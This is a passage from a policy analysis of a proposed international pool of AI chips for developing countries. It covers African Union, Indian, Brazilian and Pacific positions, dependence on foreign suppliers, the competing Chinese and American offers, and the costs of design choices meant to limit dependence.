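African governments put more weight on control. In the AU Peace and Security Council's April *Communiqué* (2026), African Union ministers called for sovereignty over "the entire AI ecosystem". They favoured policies that keep data local, transfer technology and make suppliers disclose source code. They also wanted AI in African languages and faster work on an African Fund for AI. At a meeting in Tangier the same month, officials and technology leaders defined "sovereign data" as data stored, processed and governed within Africa, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty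 and Digital Independence* (2026).

India already has a lot of compute and hopes to sell AI to others. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the February summit in New Delhi that AI would benefit the world only if countries shared it, and argued for open code, according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also invited companies to develop AI in India and "Deliver to the World". Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). They only took note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on access to AI resources. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration, which was easy because it did not require them to share anything.

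President Lula of Brazil cares more about the power of large technology companies. In New Delhi he warned, "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination" (Brazilian government, 2026). ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports that he also argued no smaller forum could replace the UN. Brazil had hoped to use the summit to build alternatives to the dominant American companies, but *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) concludes that this agenda lost out.

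Small island states have more immediate uses in mind. Karim (2026), in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, reports that AI monitoring helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in illegal fishing fines, and that Tonga is introducing AI tools to help people deal with the government in their own language. Kanni Wignaraja, a UN official responsible for the region, called such successes "wins within a system the Pacific did not design". Barbados hosted the Bridgetown summit, where participants proposed regional pools of chips.

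Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with only five statements four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by NYU's Center on International Cooperation.

| Demand | Who has pressed it | What a pool could supply | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | India, small islands, G77 | Chips that run open models for members | Electricity, internet access and devices |
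| Ability to build AI | G77, African Union | Chip time and help from engineers | Schools, and jobs that keep researchers at home |
| Ownership of infrastructure | African Union, Brazil | A share in a jointly owned facility | Sole control, and a chip industry |
| A say in the rules | Nearly all of them | Votes on the pool's budget and access | Votes on the cap, if the United States and China set it |

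The last row shows the most serious gap, because votes inside a pool would not bind the governments that ran the cap. In May the G77 called any approach that excludes most of the world's population "neither sustainable nor acceptable". That objection applies fairly well to the two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The African demand for local data causes a different problem, because a regional pool could train only on its host state's data if each country required its data to stay within its borders. The Tangier definition is more helpful, because it would allow a Senegalese ministry to use a site in Kenya. AIthropology Lab's *Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026) reports that a group of African data protection authorities, chaired by Ghana's Arnold Kavaarpuo, is designing common rules for moving data between countries. A pool's treaty could also keep each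 member's data under that member's own law wherever the computers are, as "data embassies" do.

### Which countries could use a share

A guarantee of 100 H100s would be worth far more to some countries than to others. In the United Nations' 2025 financing report, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

| Tier | Typical position | Likely value of 100 pooled H100s |
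|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no AI strategy | Low until people can use them |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic machines in universities or ministries, a small but growing group of specialists | High |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster, new start-ups | High, mainly for large training runs |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National computing platforms, stable power, a skilled workforce | Moderate, as extra capacity and a backup |
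| 4, "AI developers" | Large domestic compute and home-grown foundation models | Very low |

To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity, which is a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and international collaboration. A government with this capacity could test AI in public services, train its own specialists and negotiate as an informed party. Guterres expects the capacity needed to be similar in most countries at first, which is a reasonable argument for giving every member the same minimum share.

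A pool supplies only compute and perhaps some ready-made models, so a country with few research teams may use little of its share. Suppose two countries have the same guarantee of 100 H100s, or 876,000 chip-hours a year. One has 50 research teams that each use 10,000 chip-hours a year. Together they use 500,000 chip-hours, or 57% of the country's share, and at $2 per chip-hour that compute is worth $1 million. The other country has two such teams, which use 2% of its share, worth $40,000.

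The second country would often do better with money for teachers, cables and electricity. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that an estimated 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Even successful training programmes may lose their graduates, since an estimated 42% of top AI researchers work abroad.

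Weak infrastructure is less of an obstacle to research when the chips are powered somewhere else, as the pool's would be. A team needs laptops, a few hours of reliable power and an internet connection. Uploading the data for the Wolof model in the earlier example, about 1.1 terabytes, would take ten days at 10 megabits per second. Most of it would be public text that the pool could already have in storage, so the team might have to send only a small part. Downloading the finished model would take about 80 minutes.

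Hospital data would be harder to move. At the same speed, 100,000 CT scans of 500 megabytes each would take 15 months to upload, so the ministry would have to send hard drives by courier. Schools without electricity could not use an AI tutor even if a pool supplied the compute.

A pool could replace the commercial cloud in Guterres's plan for the lowest two tiers. It could also let tier 0 members convert part of their share into training and internet connections for the first four years, since Guterres thinks a well-funded country could move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Guterres also suggests that creditors cancel some of a country's debt if it spends the same amount on AI capacity. A government could use such a swap to build the power lines that a pool's budget would not cover.

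At the other end, 100 chips would add little to what the largest developing countries already have. Brazil has about 0.2% of the world's computing power, according to a speaker in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). If that share still holds, it amounts to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the guarantee would add 0.25% to that. Brazil and India would have to join for other reasons, such as influence, a backup or regional leadership. The natural users are countries between these extremes, with some trained people and very few chips.

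### The argument that a pool leaves its members dependent

Southern governments and researchers complain most often about dependence on foreign AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries might come to rely on outside systems, including some trained on their own national data. Okolo and Raji describe how this happens. A country without compute or specialists adopts systems designed for other places. The systems fit local conditions badly, and the profits and expertise accumulate abroad, which makes it even harder for local companies to compete.

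A pool would still leave the Global South dependent on companies in a few countries for chips, replacement parts and technical support. Most AI programs rely on software written for one brand of chip, usually Nvidia's, so users can't easily switch suppliers. Countries that supply the equipment can also spread their rules through it. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, points out that purchasing decisions, technical standards and switching costs help determine whose rules take effect abroad.

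Whoever supplies access can also threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues observe that some states share AI to help poorer countries decide their own future, while others want allies and markets. States that want allies and markets may regard pressure on recipients as a success, even though the first group would see it as a failure. A donor can sincerely hold both motives, so a generous offer today is weak evidence of how it will behave in a dispute.

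Coercion would be especially tempting under a cap, because members would have given up the right to build their own large clusters. If a small state planned to vote against the United States on an unrelated matter, an American official could pressure it just by mentioning that the pool's next export licence was under review.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of pooling can reply that no country can be completely independent. Very few countries can make advanced chips, and even the European Union, which has much more money than most members of a pool, buys them from American companies. For most states, the realistic alternatives to pooling are renting from a foreign cloud company or buying a small cluster of imported chips.

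| | Renting from a foreign cloud | Small national cluster | Pool with several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the chips | Foreign companies | Foreign companies | Foreign companies |
| Who could cut off access overnight | The provider or its government | Only the state itself | A host state, but only at its own site |
| How a ban on chip sales would hurt | New capacity would go to other customers | The cluster would slowly wear out | The pool would slowly wear out |
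| Who writes the terms of use | The provider | The state | The members, by vote |
| Cost of idle chips | None, if billed by the hour | The state pays | Members share it, and others can use the time |

This reply seems right but incomplete. A pool leaves a state more exposed than its own cluster would, but much less exposed than a cloud contract would. The second and third rows matter most, because a supplier's power depends heavily on how quickly a threat takes effect. The American order on Claude Fable 5 cut off users almost at once, whereas a ban on chip exports would work slowly. If 5% of a pool's chips failed each year and no replacements arrived, a pool of 10,000 would still have about 7,700 after five years, which would give members time to negotiate or find another supplier.

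A state that can afford 100 chips, keep them running and keep them busy gets more control by buying them than by joining a pool. It loses the ability to use thousands of chips for a few days, but it doesn't have to ask its neighbours for access. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let it own such a cluster at a monitored site. For a country with capable engineers, the best arrangement may be a modest cluster at home and a share in the pool for large jobs.

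### What existing programmes show

India is the clearest case of a government buying compute and getting results. In February, Modi said the government's AI programme had 38,000 GPUs available and would add 24,000 within six months (PMINDIA, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The programme rents them cheaply to start-ups. In 2025 it allotted 4,096 H100s to one of them, Sarvam, to train models for Indian languages. Three Indian companies launched AI models and apps at the summit, so public compute can evidently support a local industry where there are plenty of engineers. But the chips are imported, and Modi's figures cover the GPUs available, not how many hours people use them.

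Few countries could copy India, which has an enormous technology workforce. Its planned 62,000 GPUs would give one country six times as many chips as the 10,000-chip pool.

Africa seems to have trained people who lack computing power. A 2024 survey by Zindi, a network of African data scientists, found that only about 5% of the continent's AI practitioners had the compute they needed. That supports the case for a pool in tiers 1 and 2, although people who say they need compute don't always use it once they have it. Wider use of AI and digital tools is also limited. In the workshop that Digital Watch summarised, Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency put their adoption in Africa at 25%.

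ICAIN's pilots show that African teams can use distant supercomputers, but there are too few pilots to indicate how much computing time the whole continent would use. At the workshop, the Canadian official Alisson O'Beirne announced $10 million from Canada's development research centre, in partnership with Britain, for an "equal compute network". If all the money went on chip time at $2 an hour, it would rent about 570 H100s for a year.

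Regional centres have started to appear, but they mainly teach and exchange expertise. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). The network opened in Geneva in July, and its centres may become good places to train a pool's users. A commercial company, Cassava Technologies, has gone further and announced plans in 2025 for 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and about 12,000 across five African countries within a few years. If it succeeds, African researchers will be able to rent compute from an African company, but the chips will still come from an American supplier.

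Some projects need very little compute. The UN's industrial development agency is working with Italy, Ethiopia, Google and the International Coffee Organization to help Ethiopian coffee growers meet EU rules on deforestation. Growers who lack the required records can lose access to the European market, which is a more urgent problem for them than a shortage of AI chips.

This evidence is weakest on take-up. Governments and companies announce how many chips they have bought, but much less often report how many hours outside users consumed. Even the National Research Platform in the United States has left most of its GPU capacity idle. A pool should start with a modest number of chips per member and publish the hours each country uses, so that funders can tell whether members lack chips or people to use them.

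### The Chinese and American offers

China presents itself as the defender of countries without much AI. At the Global Dialogue, its ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This is a narrower idea than the African Union's, because a country can choose freely between two foreign products while making neither itself.

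Its diplomatic effort began well before that. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a group of countries interested in AI capacity-building, and representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, attended, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. In July 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 30 countries have since joined. China also supports the new UN network, and Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member. At the network's launch, the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian asked for more work on training people and applying AI, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

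None of this obliges China to supply chips, and it may have few to spare because its own companies want more. Its open models are a more useful offer for now, since anyone can download and keep them. Before relying on a pool hosted by WAICO, a member should ask who would own the machines and how the member could leave.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" AI exports, in which groups of American companies supply chips, data systems, models, security and applications as a single package. Government loans and guarantees can help foreign buyers pay. Such a package could give a country working AI much sooner than a treaty could, but it could also tie every layer to American suppliers, so that replacing one part would mean replacing several.

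American companies have made approaches too. The African Union Commission signed an agreement with Google in February to advance "sovereign AI", according to the African Union (2026). Two months later, African ministers demanded control of the entire AI ecosystem. The agreement and the demand are compatible if sovereignty means being able to set terms and change partners, but hard to reconcile if it means doing without foreign companies.

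The American government is much less willing to accept common rules. In September Trump promised the General Assembly that it would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance". The American government endorsed the voluntary text in New Delhi, so it doesn't object to cooperation itself. But a guarantee of compute needs binding duties, such as a promise to license replacement chips, and it has rejected those.

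However, the United States does negotiate with China. From the G77's point of view, those talks could lead to the worst arrangement, in which the two governments set the limits privately and every other country chooses which of them to buy from.

### Does the rivalry help buyers?

A country is usually better off with two AI suppliers than one. If it can turn to Chinese models, it has less to fear from an American ban, and the United States and China have both offered training, finance and partnerships, partly to keep the other out. In September, two other leaders gave poorer countries some hope of further choices. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that every region should develop its own computing power, and South Korean President Lee Jae Myung promised a global AI hub in South Korea involving development banks, industry and universities.

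But a buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Once a ministry has built its services on one company's chips and software, switching becomes expensive and the supplier can raise its price. Sellers can also demand exclusivity. A government might get cheap American chips on condition that it keeps Chinese equipment out of its data centres, but it would then lose the competition between suppliers that got it the discount.

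Most governments also bargain alone. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) predicts that African states will keep negotiating individually with the dominant blocs unless they adopt the African Union's AI strategy as a common starting point. O'Beirne made a similar case for joint action at the workshop.

Joint buying would get the members of a pool a better deal on services and support, but probably little power over chipmakers. An order for 10,000 H100s would be worth about $310 million, but if the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers will add that many about every three hours. Nvidia would therefore lose only a tiny share of its sales if a hundred small countries bought elsewhere.

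Under a cap, those countries would get more bargaining power from their consent than from their purchases. The large powers would need them to admit inspectors, report smuggled chips and refuse to host secret data centres. A country with cheap electricity and no AI industry could badly damage an agreement by staying outside it. The G77 could therefore ask for much more than its purchases would justify, as long as its members withheld their consent together.

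Poorer countries should settle the pool's size, supply and rules in the same negotiation as the cap, while the United States and China still need their signatures. The two powers compete for partners today, but under a cap they would run the monitoring together and might both prefer to limit other countries' compute. Their rivalry would no longer protect a member of the pool from a decision both powers supported.

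### Reducing dependence, and what it costs

Members can design the pool to limit their dependence, but each measure adds expense, reduces speed or weakens funders' support. The table gives the estimated costs of some measures for a pool of 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $175 million a year at commercial rates. The salaries, failure rate and loss of speed are assumptions.

| Choice | What it protects against | Approximate cost |
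|---|---|---|
| Five regional sites instead of one | A single host state cutting everyone off | The largest legal run takes six days instead of 28 hours |
| 100 local engineers, 20 at each site | Reliance on foreign technicians | $5 million a year at $50,000 each |
| Software that runs on several brands of chip | Being tied to one supplier | $17.5 million a year in lost computing, if it runs 10% slower |
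| Spare chips for three years | A sudden ban on exports | $46.5 million, if 5% of chips fail each year |
| Votes for poorer members | Funders changing the terms alone | Slower decisions, and perhaps less money from funders |

If members spread the cost of the spare chips over three years, the three items with prices come to about $38 million a year, or a little over a fifth of the pool's budget. That is a lot to spend on insurance, but it would be worth paying if the pool replaces members' right to build. It would be harder to justify if the pool only gives researchers extra computing time.

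Hiring local staff is probably the best use of the pool's money. They would learn to repair the machines, adapt models and help new users, and those skills would remain in the region if the pool closed. But the pool could draw the best people away from nearby universities, which are also short of skilled staff. To limit this, it could let its engineers teach part-time and recruit some of its staff from Africans and Latin Americans who now work abroad.

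Portable software is easier to require at the start than to add later. According to AIthropology Lab, Kavaarpuo, the Ghanaian regulator, suggests that governments use their purchasing power to demand systems they can audit, move and replace. A pool could write the same conditions into its contracts and test them once a year by moving a real service from one supplier's chips to another's. It could meet part of the African Union's demand for source code by using open software wherever possible, though chipmakers would be very unlikely to reveal the code inside their chips.

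Regional sites would give governments some of the ownership they want, but the sites need dependable electricity. The chips at a site with 2,000 H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts before cooling. The countries with the least reliable electricity most need help but would be poor hosts, so the sites would tend to go to the stronger economies in each region. Kenya or South Africa might then gain some of the power over its neighbours that they had feared the United States would have. The treaty could limit that power by having members take turns managing the site and keep copies of essential models and data at a second site.
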